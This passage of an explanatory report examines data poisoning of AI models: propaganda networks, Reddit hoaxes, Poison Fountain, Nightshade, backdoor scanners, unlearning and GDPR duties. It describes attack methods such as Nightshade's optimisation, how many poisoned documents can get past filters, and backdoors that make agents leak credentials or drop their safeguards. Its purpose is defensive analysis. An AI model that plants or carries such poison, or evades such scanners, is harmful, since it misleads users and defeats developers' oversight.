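| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | Latvian election, in Russian | Citing hostile-state sources | 34.6% |
| ISD | 300 queries in five languages | Containing Russian state-attributed content | 18% |

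These percentages measure different things, so they don't show a trend. They also give almost no information about training, because all these audits tested finished chatbots, mostly with search available.

GDI's blocklist trial comes closest to separating the two. Claude's search results included at least one of the 191 listed sites for 30 of 34 answers without the blocklist, but for only one with it. Yet about as many answers agreed with the claim, 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. Other websites may have carried the same claims, or Claude may have learned some of them in training, but 34 answers are too few to show whether blocking the sites had any effect.

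### Has Pravda material reached training data?

DFRLab looked for the network in Common Crawl, a web archive that supplies many training sets. It found that the archive held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later (*Pravda in the pipeline*, 2026). The site gives crawlers a full directory of its pages, which makes them easy to collect.

A page in Common Crawl may not end up in a training set. Graf and colleagues found that between 5.5% and 7.2% of their test pages passed one developer's filters. If Pravda pages passed at the same rate, 2,200 to 2,900 of them would remain. The true number could be far lower, since the network republishes the same articles on many sites and developers usually remove duplicates.

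Nobody has yet been able to test whether these pages changed a model. DFRLab needed a large model not trained to act as an assistant, so it used the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights. That model's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles.

DFRLab therefore tried older propaganda. It gave the model the opening of a January 2023 article in which the Russian state broadcaster RT made false claims about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model continued the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times in 2023, so it was very probably in the model's training data. Completing the article doesn't show that the model would make the same claims in answer to an ordinary question, which DFRLab didn't test.

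Results for other campaigns were mixed. Common Crawl contained nearly 10,000 pages from Reliable Russian News, part of a Russian operation called Doppelgänger, but DFRLab couldn't get the model to reproduce any of them. The archived pages DFRLab checked from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, contained no article text, because the articles load only when a browser runs a script. But Glassbridge sites also carry paid press releases that load without a script, and some of these reached the model. It reproduced one release, from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN about a documentary on the Iraq War, almost word for word.

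DFRLab nevertheless concludes that propaganda has already compromised training data, and that Pravda's pages "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on Russian foreign policy. It cites the 250-document experiment, but that experiment planted a backdoor that made models produce gibberish. It didn't test whether 250 articles can change a model's answers about a war that millions of other pages discuss. The evidence shows only that Pravda apparently tried to poison models and that its pages are in a common source of training data.

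### State media written for people

The best evidence that governments have influenced models through training data involves state-coordinated news rather than a covert attack. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues compared Chinese state-coordinated news with CulturaX, a public collection of training text. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language part, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, up to 24% matched.

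The researchers tested whether commercial models had trained on such text by giving them the first half of distinctive state-media phrases. The models completed 3–10% of the phrases correctly, at least as often as they completed general web text. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, later found substantially higher rates in newer models.

The team then trained Llama 2, with 13 billion weights, on additional state-coordinated articles. After training on only 6,400 documents, it gave a more pro-government answer than the original model in nearly 80% of comparisons when the questions were in Chinese. Because the team trained an existing model on a concentrated set of these articles, the result shows that such text can change a model's answers, but not how much it changed those of any commercial product.

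Commercial models show the pattern this effect would produce. Nine annotators compared answers to the same questions in Chinese and English without knowing which language each had come from. They rated the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 75.3% of the time. Across 37 countries, models also tended to describe governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less press freedom. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that the international result is only a correlation. Text by ordinary people who avoid criticising their government could also contribute to it.

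State media can make up a large part of a model's training data in some languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which catalogues 118 million state-media articles, reports that state media makes up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur.

Governments wrote most of this material to influence people, not models, so it doesn't count as data poisoning, though its effect on users may be the same. Waight and colleagues warn that governments now have a stronger reason to control the media in order to influence models. An article written to influence both people and models would be very hard to classify.

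### The president who died of rabies

In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's search engine showed users a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The story came from r/poisonai, a group on Reddit whose members post absurd falsehoods in the hope that AI models will absorb them. In the story, Vice President JD Vance had bitten Trump after Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said the bite would confer superpowers.

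The Reddit group started in January 2026 and had 45,000 subscribers, according to Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reported 46,000 in August. AdNews calls the group r/poison, but the Reddit spokesperson it quotes calls it r/poisonai. Reddit has taken no action against the group because it regards the posts as obvious satire.

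The details of the false answer point to retrieval manipulation, but some reports treated it as a case of poisoned training. AdNews wrote that DuckDuckGo's model "absorbed and regurgitated" the story, and the OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), another AI-generated entry, uses the term "data poisoning" in its title.

The answer came from Search Assist, which scans the web and writes a short answer from the pages it finds, according to DuckDuckGo's help pages. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) reports that the answer cited an article from a site called WKNA49, which had presented the joke as news, and an unrelated ABC News report. Tom's Guide says the feature drew on Reddit itself, but in either case, it would have found the material through search.

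The timing also suggests that training was not the cause. The story gave 7 June as the date of Trump's death, and reports of the false answer appeared by 25 June. A developer would have had to collect the story, train a model on it and release that model within 18 days. DuckDuckGo would also have had to adopt the new model, because its AI tools run on models from Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI (Dellinger, 2026, *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*). DuckDuckGo said that someone had "deliberately tricked" Search Assist, and it corrected the result without waiting for any of those companies to retrain a model.

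The group's posts may still end up in training data, since developers value Reddit's conversations, but there is no evidence that the posts have changed a model. If a model is trained on them, the joke could be hard for it to learn as fact, because vast numbers of accurate pages mention Trump being alive after 7 June.

### Other planted hoaxes

In early 2026, a writer used a similar trick to get ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI search tools to tell users that he was exceptionally good at eating hot dogs. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) discussed it in a blog post, *Poisoning AI Training Data*. Web search is a more likely explanation than poisoned training data, because Google's search tools build their answers from web pages and hardly any other page would cover the subject. One of Schneier's readers reported trying something similar with a comment of his own and finding that text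 retrieved from the web took precedence over what the model had learned.

Attackers may not need a whole web page for this. In 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, a researcher named Triedman says a snippet of text in a single comment could fairly consistently make AI agents output spam. Companies already sell the legitimate version of this service, helping brands appear in chatbots' answers. Carl Miller counts more than 50 of them worldwide in *AI Manipulation*. He stresses that planting pages for search works immediately and does not change the model.

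A hoax could show that planted text had reached training, but it would need a different design. The experimenter would invent several diseases, publish pages about half of them, and keep the rest private as a comparison. They would question each new model with search turned off. If the models answered more accurately about the published diseases than the private ones, the pages must have entered training. The experimenter would also have to keep journalists from writing about the hoax, since their articles would enter training too. Inventing something harmless instead, such as a village or a minor poet, would avoid misleading patients.

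### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, which launched in January 2026, is an open attempt to damage models through their training data. Its website says that machine intelligence threatens the human species and that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An anonymous member told *The Register* that the people behind it work for major US AI companies (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*).

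The project supplies website owners with a constantly changing stream of bad data to hide in their pages, where visitors won't notice it but crawlers may collect it. The member described this data as code containing logic errors and other bugs. The project aims to degrade a model's abilities in general, which makes this an availability attack with no trigger.

When Landymore wrote about the project a week after its launch, nobody knew how many websites would take part or whether developers could easily filter the data out. A literature search found no later measurements of participation or ease of filtering, and no evidence that anyone has traced a model's faults to the project.

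The laboratory evidence gives reasons to doubt that the project would do much. Faulty code without a trigger competes with an enormous amount of working code, and ordinary programmers already publish plenty of bugs. Developers also know about the project and can look for its output. But they can't easily spot a subtle logic error by reading the code, and running every scraped program to check it would be expensive. A small loss of coding ability would also be hard to distinguish from normal variation between training runs, so a partial success might go unnoticed.

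### How Nightshade changes an image

Some artists poison their own pictures to discourage companies from training on them without permission. The best-known tool for this, the University of Chicago's Nightshade, makes an image generator learn the wrong meaning of a word (Shan et al., *Nightshade*, 2024).

Suppose an artist has painted a dog. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion don't learn directly from pixels. An encoder first converts each picture into a shorter list of numbers that represents its main features. Nightshade takes a picture of something else, such as a cat, and searches for small changes to the dog painting that make its features resemble the cat's:

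minimise distance(*E*(*x* + *δ*), *E*(*a*)), while keeping the visible change from *δ* below a limit

Here *x* is the dog painting, *δ* is the change to its pixels, *a* is the cat picture and *E* is the encoder. A person checking the altered painting would still see a dog, matching the caption "dog", and find nothing wrong. But the generator receives the word "dog" together with the features of a cat. After enough such examples, a user who asks for a dog gets something more like a cat.

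Image generators train on hundreds of millions of pictures, but an attacker can target one concept without millions of poisoned ones, because these compete only with other pictures of that concept. In the dataset that Shan and colleagues examined, more than 92% of concepts each appeared in less than 0.04% of images. Poisoned pictures also reinforce one another because they all link a word such as "dog" to the same wrong features, while genuine pictures of dogs vary in breed, pose and background.

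With fewer than 100 poisoned images, the researchers could corrupt a chosen prompt in Stable Diffusion XL. They did this while training an existing model further on about 100,000 clean images. A concept that appears in 0.04% of those has only 40 clean examples:

100,000 × 0.0004 = 40

A full training set of 600 million images would contain 240,000 of the same concept. A hundred poisoned images might therefore have much less effect on a model trained from scratch, or on one later trained on many more clean examples.

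The damage also spreads to related prompts. Generators represent words with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers, so changing the response to "dog" also affects "puppy", "husky" and "wolf". Poisoning "fantasy art" affected requests for dragons that didn't contain that phrase. When the researchers attacked many concepts at once, the damage overlapped until the model could no longer produce meaningful images of most other things either.

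These results come from the laboratory. Artists have used Nightshade on real work, but a literature search found no case in which anyone traced a commercial generator's errors to it. It is also unknown whether enough of the treated pictures get through developers' filters to affect a model.

### Removing the protection

*LightShed* (Foerster et al., 2025) showed that a developer could find and clean many of the pictures altered with Nightshade. Because Nightshade is publicly available, anyone can run it on ordinary images to get matching clean and altered pairs. The researchers used such pairs to train a neural network to output only the change Nightshade had made.

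This network outputs almost nothing for an unprotected picture, so a strong output means someone has altered the image. LightShed detected Nightshade's changes with 99.98% accuracy. It then subtracts the estimated change, leaving a picture close enough to the original for a generator to learn from. The method also worked against other protection tools. The researchers presented it as a warning to artists and an argument for better protection.

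Earlier research had reached a similar conclusion about tools meant to stop a generator from imitating one artist's style, such as Glaze, made by the same Chicago group. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, summarises a study in which steps as simple as resizing a picture weakened the protection. The study also found that artists are at a lasting disadvantage because they have to choose a method before publishing, while someone who wants to copy their style can wait and try every technique that appears later. A new version of Nightshade might defeat LightShed, but it couldn't protect pictures that scrapers have already collected.

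### Attack or defence?

Shan and colleagues propose Nightshade as a last resort against companies that ignore requests not to scrape. They argue that developers will have more reason to pay for licences if poisoned pictures make unauthorised scraping risky enough. An artist who uses the tool alters only their own work, and the altered work does no harm unless somebody trains a model on it.

Critics can reply that the harm spreads beyond the company that took the picture. A user who had no part in the scraping may get the wrong image, and a researcher who uses a public dataset in good faith may end up with a damaged model. Once artists publish their work, they can't choose who trains on it.

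Nightshade fits the usual technical definition of data poisoning, but people disagree about whether using it is wrong. Wilkowski describes an article in *The Conversation* that compares poisoning by artists to civil disobedience, and even to Rosa Parks' refusal to give up her seat. He is sceptical, mainly because protecting individual pictures doesn't change how the industry works. LightShed raises the reverse question of whether removing the poison is wrong, since it cleans a developer's data but also strips artists of a protection they chose.

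Poison Fountain is harder to call self-defence. Its contributors publish faulty code only so that models will learn from it, so they aren't protecting their own work. They also want to damage the whole technology.

### Privacy leaks

A literature search found no confirmed case outside the laboratory in which poisoned training data made a model reveal someone's private information. Models have leaked memorised data without poisoning in published cases. In DFRLab's tests, for example, Llama 3.1 reproduced phone numbers and addresses from press releases that Glassbridge-linked firms had distributed. Those details were already public, and nobody had planted data to make the model memorise them.

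The lack of cases is only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen. A thief would want to keep a successful attack secret, unlike propagandists and protesters, who want many people to see the result. If a patient's record number appeared in a chatbot's answer, it would look like ordinary memorisation. To tell the difference, the clinic would have to find the planted messages in its training files, retrain the model without them, and check whether the leak stopped.

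Thieves may also have little reason to poison a model. It takes months and may recover nothing, whereas a stolen password can open the clinic's whole database in an afternoon.

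## How can developers prevent, detect or remove poison?

An attack may leave no visible sign, so developers have to guard against poison without knowing whether any is present. They can keep poison out of the training data, limit its effect during training, look for it in the finished model, or check the model's output.

### Knowing where data came from

Some image datasets now publish hashes of their files. Developers can use these to detect files that change later, but not files that were already poisoned when the maintainers recorded the hashes. Carlini and colleagues suggested delaying Wikipedia's snapshots, but this has a similar limit because editors might not notice a false edit.

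Records of origin, also called provenance, help against more kinds of attack. They list who supplied each item, when, and by what route. They don't show whether an item is false, but if the clinic's staff find one suspicious message, they can look up which account sent it and examine everything else from that account. Staff can also limit how many messages each account contributes. With a limit of five, an attacker who wants 40 poisoned examples in the files needs at least eight accounts. The clinic should keep similar records of what it downloads, since Minnich and colleagues warn about both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints.

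A web page is harder to trace because its owner may not have written all of it. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers remove readers' comments before extracting a page's text, or filter them separately from the article. Developers could also give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and compare copies of a page from each crawl to find text added by visitors. Removing comments would prevent almost all poisoning by this route if the software could recognise every comment section, but it would also discard useful answers from other readers. Comparing copies would flag every page with an active discussion.

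Makers of website software could also help by making their default comment settings stricter. Graf and colleagues found 84,429 pages where people could comment without an account, and 66,541 of them used WordPress. When they installed WordPress with its default settings, it accepted automated comments without a login. A stricter default could therefore close up to 79% of these open forms, though only on sites that adopted it.

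### How much a filter has to catch

Developers already filter web text, but mainly for quality. Graf and colleagues found that removing duplicate documents did not change how many planted comments survived, and an attacker can have a language model word each comment differently anyway. In one test, a comment claiming that gravity doesn't exist in Australia passed the filters, with a quality score about 300 times the minimum.

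A filter designed to catch poison would need high recall, which is the share of poisoned documents it removes. Souly and colleagues could plant their gibberish backdoor with 250 documents but not with 100. To get back to the level at which that attack failed, a filter must let through no more than 100 of the *N* poisoned documents that reach it:

required recall = 1 − 100 ÷ *N*

| Poisoned documents reaching the filter | Recall needed |
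|---|---|
| 250 | 60% |
| 2,500 | 96% |
| 25,000 | 99.6% |
| 250,000 | 99.96% |

A mediocre filter is enough if the attacker plants only 250 documents, but the attacker can plant more. A filter that catches 99% of poisoned documents will still leave 250 in the training set if the attacker plants 25,000. Planting that many would take about 630,000 web comments instead of 6,300, at the inclusion rate Graf and colleagues estimated. That hundredfold increase in work might deter a prankster but not a government.

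Raising recall usually means accepting more false alarms. Suppose a corpus contains a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a filter catches 99% of the poison but also flags 1% of the harmless documents:

Poisoned documents flagged: 250 × 0.99 ≈ 248

Harmless documents flagged: 1 billion × 0.01 ≈ 10 million

Only about one in 40,000 flagged documents is poisoned. At a minute each, checking all of them would take one person about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 years of full-time work.

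The developer could instead delete everything the filter flags. Losing 1% of a web corpus may be acceptable overall, since the filters that Graf and colleagues tested already reject about 19 pages in 20, but it could increase the share of false pages on a subject if the loss falls mainly there. Suppose 1,000 accurate pages and 250 false ones discuss the blood thinner and ibuprofen, and a filter that is too sensitive to drug advice deletes 600 of the accurate pages and 125 of the false ones. The false share rises from 20% to 24%.

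Fine-tuning data is much easier to check. The same filter would flag about 240 of the clinic's 20,000 examples, including nearly all of the 40 poisoned ones, and a nurse could read all 240 in an afternoon. Real filters may do far worse, as they did against Furukawa and Oprea's extraction poison.

### Why false claims get past filters

A filter can detect random characters without any knowledge of the world by using a language model to measure the probability *p* of each token. For tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 200,000, the average of −log *p* is at least 12.2, so the passage's perplexity is at least 200,000.

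A false sentence barely stands out by this measure. Suppose an attacker replaces "unsafe" (probability 0.95) with "safe" (probability 0.05) in a 20-token sentence about the blood thinner. That token's −log *p* rises from 0.05 to 3.0, but the average over the sentence rises by only about 0.15, which increases the perplexity by 16%. Ordinary differences in writing style can easily change perplexity by more than that.

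A filter can catch a false sentence only if it has a way to check the claim. Developers can compare claims with a reference work, but many subjects don't have one, and a new study that overturns old medical advice would look much like poison.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in better prose before they train on them. To test whether this removes poison, Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of it in pages that had passed all the quality filters. They then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each page in the style of Wikipedia, in passages of up to 225 words.

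| Planted material | Pages | What survived |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 257 | 1.2% |
| A question repeated word for word after a trigger | 310 | 1.0% |
| A harmful answer after a trigger | 300 | The trigger in 6.7%, the content of the answer in 70.0% |
| A claim that one company is better than its rival | 300 | 65.3% |

Rewriting destroyed nearly everything that depended on exact characters. It kept about two-thirds of the claims, because a paraphrase is supposed to preserve meaning. These claims compared companies, and a rewriting model might treat a well-known medical error differently, perhaps correcting it. The trigger in the main results was also a meaningless string, and an ordinary phrase, such as the company name that Hu and colleagues used in file paths, might survive rewriting more often.

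### Training many models and taking a vote

A filter that worked in the past may not keep working, because an attacker can study it and adapt. Unlike filters, partition-and-vote methods provide a guarantee. Li and colleagues include one such method, published by Levine and Feizi in 2021, among the defences developers can use during training.

The developer divides the training data into separate parts by a fixed rule, trains one model on each part, and has the models vote on every answer. Each document goes into only one part, so adding a poisoned document can change at most one vote. Suppose 1,000 models vote on whether the blood thinner is safe to take with ibuprofen, with 700 votes for "unsafe" and 300 for "safe". Each switched vote narrows the gap of 400 by two, so the attacker needs at least 200 poisoned documents to force a tie, whatever the documents contain.

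This protection requires splitting the data into very small parts. To withstand 250 poisoned documents, the winning answer must lead by more than 500 votes, so the developer needs at least 501 models even if they all agree. Souly's largest model has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens. Dividing those tokens among 501 models would give each about 519 million, which at 20 tokens per weight is enough for a model with 26 million weights. Hundreds of models that small can't replace one large model, because none would be trained on enough text to become a capable chatbot.

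Counting the votes is also difficult when the models write text, because two correct paragraphs rarely use the same words. The models could vote on each token instead, but then all 501 would have to run for every token, and an attacker who won a single close vote could change the rest of the answer. The method also gives obscure facts little protection. If only five web pages mention one of the clinic's doctors, at most five models have learned anything about her, and a few dozen false pages could outvote them. The method is better suited to smaller tasks with fixed answers, such as sorting patients' messages by urgency.

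### Scanning a downloaded model

The clinic may want to check a downloaded model for backdoors before using it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft developed for open-weight models. The scanner uses memorisation, the same weakness that exposes patients' records. The researchers found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples more readily than clean examples from the same fine-tuning.

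The scanner first prompts the model, under 510 different settings, with only the markers that normally come before a user's message. The model often responds with training examples. The scanner then looks for strings that recur in these outputs and tests pieces of them as possible triggers by putting them in front of ordinary questions. A real trigger tends to make the answer more predictable and very different from the usual one. It also makes the model process the trigger almost separately from the question, which shows up in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the processing of the others. Finally, the scanner tests the ten best candidates on more questions and flags the model if any candidate changes the model's behaviour enough.

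A search for a backdoor doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because many backdoors also respond to part of it. In one small model, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) that repeated a hostile sentence when the trigger was present, and five of six that wrote insecure code. In the hostile-sentence test, it flagged none of 13 clean models. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%, because a scanner with that rate would have a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. A company that scans thousands of models would need a much more precise estimate. The hostile-sentence test also covered only one backdoor, because all 41 models had the same trigger and response and differed only in the underlying model and how it was fine-tuned.

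Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't give the scanner the trigger or the planted response, but they chose a scoring method to suit each behaviour. One method measured how similar the triggered answers were, and the other counted security flaws in code. To find a backdoor that gives bad drug advice, the clinic would have to design a scoring method for such advice, which means guessing what the attacker planted.

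The researchers also focused on fixed phrases as triggers, and warn that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore phrases that only resemble the trigger. Microsoft adds that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and recommends using it alongside other defences. If the clinic scanned its own fine-tuned model, the first step might also reveal patients' messages.

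### What the tester needs to know

Other detection methods vary in how much prior knowledge they require. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) assumes nothing about the trigger or the behaviour and doesn't run the model. It ranks the tokens in the vocabulary by a statistic calculated from the weights, and one of the trigger's tokens came first for all 14 ordinary backdoors. The two models had fewer than 400 million weights each. In eight further models, trained with a penalty meant to defeat the method, the trigger no longer came first overall but still did in some parts of the network.

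ICLScan, an earlier scanner, requires the planted behaviour as an input. Even when Bullwinkel and colleagues gave it the exact hostile sentence, the share of backdoored models it detected ranged from zero to two-thirds across the four model families they compared.

A trigger can also be a subject or situation with no fixed wording. In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to identify such triggers when they already knew the planted behaviour. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

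*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that finds prompts related to a backdoor's trigger without finding the trigger itself. One of the test models dropped its safeguards when a request appeared between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. For this model, the method found requests to role-play as an archaic character. None of these prompts activated the backdoor, but they would give a tester a good idea of where to look for the trigger.

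Backdoors are much easier to detect when developers already know the trigger. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), features inside the network separated prompts with a known trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But the features that identified the trigger didn't always control the response, so developers who locate a backdoor may still not know how to disable it.

Trigger scanners can't detect a falsehood that a model repeats without a trigger. If poisoned web pages have taught the clinic's model that ibuprofen is safe with the blood thinner, the model could pass all these scans and still give that advice to every patient who asks.

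### Training the poison away

Training on clean data is unreliable against unknown poison, and some kinds of training can make backdoors harder to detect. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that this happened in the *Sleeper Agents* experiments with adversarial training, which trains a model on prompts designed to make it misbehave.

More specialised training has had some success. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites research in which targeted latent adversarial training improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger. This method disturbs a model's internal state while training it to behave well. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes using reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger, so that the developer would know what to train against.

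If the developer knows exactly which records are poisoned, the reliable solution is to retrain the model without them. The clinic can do this with little computing by fine-tuning a fresh copy of the model it downloaded. The original developer might have to repeat an entire pretraining run. Machine unlearning methods are meant to achieve the same result with much less computing.

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier and a 355-million-weight version of GPT-2 fine-tuned to judge film reviews. They gave each method a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computing used in the original training, both generous allowances. None consistently matched retraining.

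When poison had cut the image classifier's overall accuracy to 69.6%, further training on the clean images raised it to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% that retraining achieved, but the same method typically failed when the poison targeted particular images. Gradient ascent, which reverses the training steps for the poisoned examples, left the classifier with 10% accuracy against the first attack, no better than guessing among ten categories.

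A standard membership test would have missed many of these failures, because it suggested that most methods had erased the poisoned examples. Pawelczyk's team used a more sensitive test, for which they had added random noise to 1.5% of the training examples and recorded it. After unlearning, the models' responses to small changes in those examples were still correlated with the noise, so the examples had left a trace.

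The researchers suggest two reasons. Poisoned examples may move a model's weights further than ordinary ones do, so reversing the change takes more steps than the budget allows. They may also move the weights in directions that clean examples hardly affect, so training on clean data wouldn't move them back. The second explanation fits the backdoors that survive clean training, but the researchers checked both only on much simpler models.

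### When some of the poison is missing

Later research mostly supports the warning about unlearning. *MUBox* (2025), a set of tests on image classifiers, also found that how well unlearning works varies greatly with the type of attack. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) found that traces of ordinary data remain after a model unlearns it, so the weakness isn't limited to poison.

Developers are also unlikely to have a complete list of the poisoned records, and without one, even retraining can fail. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports experiments in which 1% of the training data had been manipulated. Retraining without the 80% of manipulated records that were known didn't remove the damage, because the other 20% (0.2% of all the data) were still in the training data.

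In this situation, unlearning can sometimes do better than retraining. One method, Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), weakens the parts of a network most closely tied to the known poison. It removed one kind of backdoor when researchers had identified only 10% of the manipulated data. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) introduced a version that removed poison more effectively and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

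*Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons* describes a method that traces a wrong answer to the training examples that caused it, so that developers can retrain without them. The method worked against three attacks on image models. Tracing a chatbot's false statement through billions of documents would be a much larger task.

### Checking answers and actions

Developers can also check what a model writes without knowing whether anyone poisoned it. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber and colleagues propose comparing a medical model's answers with a knowledge graph, a database of relationships such as which drugs treat which conditions. The graph provides a fixed reference for checking answers that vary from one attempt to the next.

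At the clinic, such a checker could flag an answer that calls ibuprofen safe with the blood thinner, whether the error came from poison, an outdated leaflet or a web search, but only if the graph included that interaction. It couldn't check a claim that a doctor had lost her licence.

Two figures commonly describe such a checker: its sensitivity, which is another name for recall, and its F1 score. The F1 score depends heavily on how common false statements are in the test. Take a hypothetical checker that catches 90% of false statements and wrongly flags 5% of true ones:

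| False statements in 1,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% | 0.92 |
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 27% | 0.41 |

A detector that scores well on a test set where half the statements are false may therefore raise many false alarms in daily use. The clinic could have a nurse review flagged answers to manage this.

Developers also need to check agents' actions. Pallakonda and colleagues trained an agent to send out login credentials whenever its system instructions gave a date in 2026. Cleaning the input wouldn't stop this unless the developer already knew the trigger, because the date is a normal part of the instructions. The researchers suggest runtime guardrails, which check an agent's actions as it works, without access to its weights or training data.

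The defences address different harms, so the clinic would need several of them:

| Defence | Untriggered falsehoods | Backdoors | Leaks of training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| File hashes | Stop files swapped after the hash was made | Same | Same |
| Records of origin | Help trace related poison once someone finds an example | Same | Same |
| Removing web comments | Blocks false claims planted in comments | Blocks triggers planted in comments | Blocks poison planted in comments |
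| Quality filters and deduplication | Weak against fluent claims | May catch odd strings | Mostly missed Furukawa and Oprea's poison |
| Rewriting | Kept about two-thirds of planted claims | Removed most meaningless triggers | Unknown |
| Partition and vote | Guarantees fixed answers against limited poison; impractical for chatbots | Same | No guarantee |
| Backdoor scanning | Does nothing | Found 36 of 41 with one fixed trigger and response | Does nothing unless a trigger causes the leak |
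| Clean training | Helps if it contradicts the falsehood | Helps if it contradicts the behaviour | Unreliable |
| Retraining without the poison | Works if the developer finds enough of it | Same | Removes the added risk, but not ordinary memorisation |
| Unlearning | Unreliable | Unreliable; some success on image models | Can leave traces |
| Knowledge-graph checker | Catches errors that the graph covers | Catches the same errors when a trigger causes them | Does nothing |
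| Guardrails for agents | Do little for false statements | Can block harmful actions | Can block some transfers, but don't stop memorisation |
| Differential privacy | Little help against hundreds of false pages | Little help against hundreds of poisoned examples | Limits what the model reveals about any one record |

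## What does data protection law require when a poisoned model lies or leaks?

If poisoned data gets past the clinic's defences, the clinic still has legal duties to the people its chatbot describes or whose information it leaks. Suppose the clinic operates in the European Union, where the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, which is any information about an identified or identifiable person. The GDPR doesn't mention data poisoning, and the clinic's duties depend mainly on what happens to people's data rather than on the kind of attack.

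The GDPR therefore does little about the bad drug advice. A general statement that ibuprofen is safe with a blood thinner isn't about any particular person, so a patient who bleeds would have to rely mainly on other law, such as negligence or product liability. The GDPR matters more for the false claim that one of the clinic's doctors has lost her licence, and for the theft of a patient's record.

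### Accuracy and security

Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The clinic must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. A near-identical rule binds the EU's own institutions, which the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees. The EDPS (2025) distinguishes this legal duty from statistical accuracy, the share of a system's answers that are correct, in its guidance on managing AI risks. If 10 of the chatbot's 10,000 answers are wrong, its statistical accuracy is 99.9%. But if all ten say that the same doctor has lost her licence, the clinic cannot use that score to defend itself against her complaint.

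Article 5(1)(f) requires the clinic to protect personal data against unauthorised processing and accidental loss or damage. Article 32 requires the clinic's security measures to suit the risk, taking into account the state of the art and the cost. The article mentions encryption, replacing names with codes, and regular testing, but it doesn't prescribe any defence against poisoning.

One inexpensive measure would be to delete record numbers from patients' messages before fine-tuning, so that the model can't memorise them. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada recommends that developers filter personal information out of training data where possible. Differential privacy gives a stronger guarantee, but the clinic might argue that it reduces accuracy too much for a medical chatbot.

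A successful attack doesn't by itself prove that the clinic broke these rules. The EU's Court of Justice established this principle in December 2023, in a case about hackers who stole data from Bulgaria's tax agency. But the court also held that the organisation has to prove its security was adequate, so the clinic would need records of which risks it considered, how it checked its training files and why it rejected other measures.

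### Who is responsible?

Most GDPR duties fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. The clinic chose to fine-tune a model on its patients' messages and to put the chatbot on its website, so it is the controller for both. It needs a legal basis for using the messages, including an exception to the general ban on processing health data. A company that only hosts the chatbot on the clinic's instructions is a processor and has its own security duties. The original model's developer is the controller for the personal data it collected for pretraining.

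Responsibility for a false statement is less clear when nobody knows where it came from. In its revised guidance on generative AI, the EDPS (2025) holds the provider responsible for output that stems from the model's original training data, but says users may be responsible for personal data that the model infers from their prompts. The claim about the doctor could have come from web pages in the pretraining data or from planted messages in the clinic's files, and the chatbot's answer alone wouldn't show which. She doesn't have to settle this before she complains, since she can ask the clinic to correct what its chatbot tells people about her.

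### What counts as a breach?

Article 4(12) defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the destruction, loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. The cause can be accidental or unlawful. Nothing in the definition is specific to trained models, so applying it to poisoning takes some interpretation:

| Event | Is it a personal data breach? |
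|---|---|
| An attacker's invented messages enter the training files | Probably not yet, if real patients' data stays unchanged and confidential |
| An intruder alters real patients' messages in the files | Yes, because of the unauthorised alteration |
| The chatbot gives a stranger a patient's record number | Yes, because of the unauthorised disclosure |
| A membership test reveals that a named person is a patient | Arguably, because it discloses something about their health |
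| The chatbot falsely says that a doctor has lost her licence | Probably not, if nobody altered or disclosed real data about her, but the claim is still inaccurate personal data |
| The chatbot says in general terms that ibuprofen is safe | No, because the statement isn't personal data |

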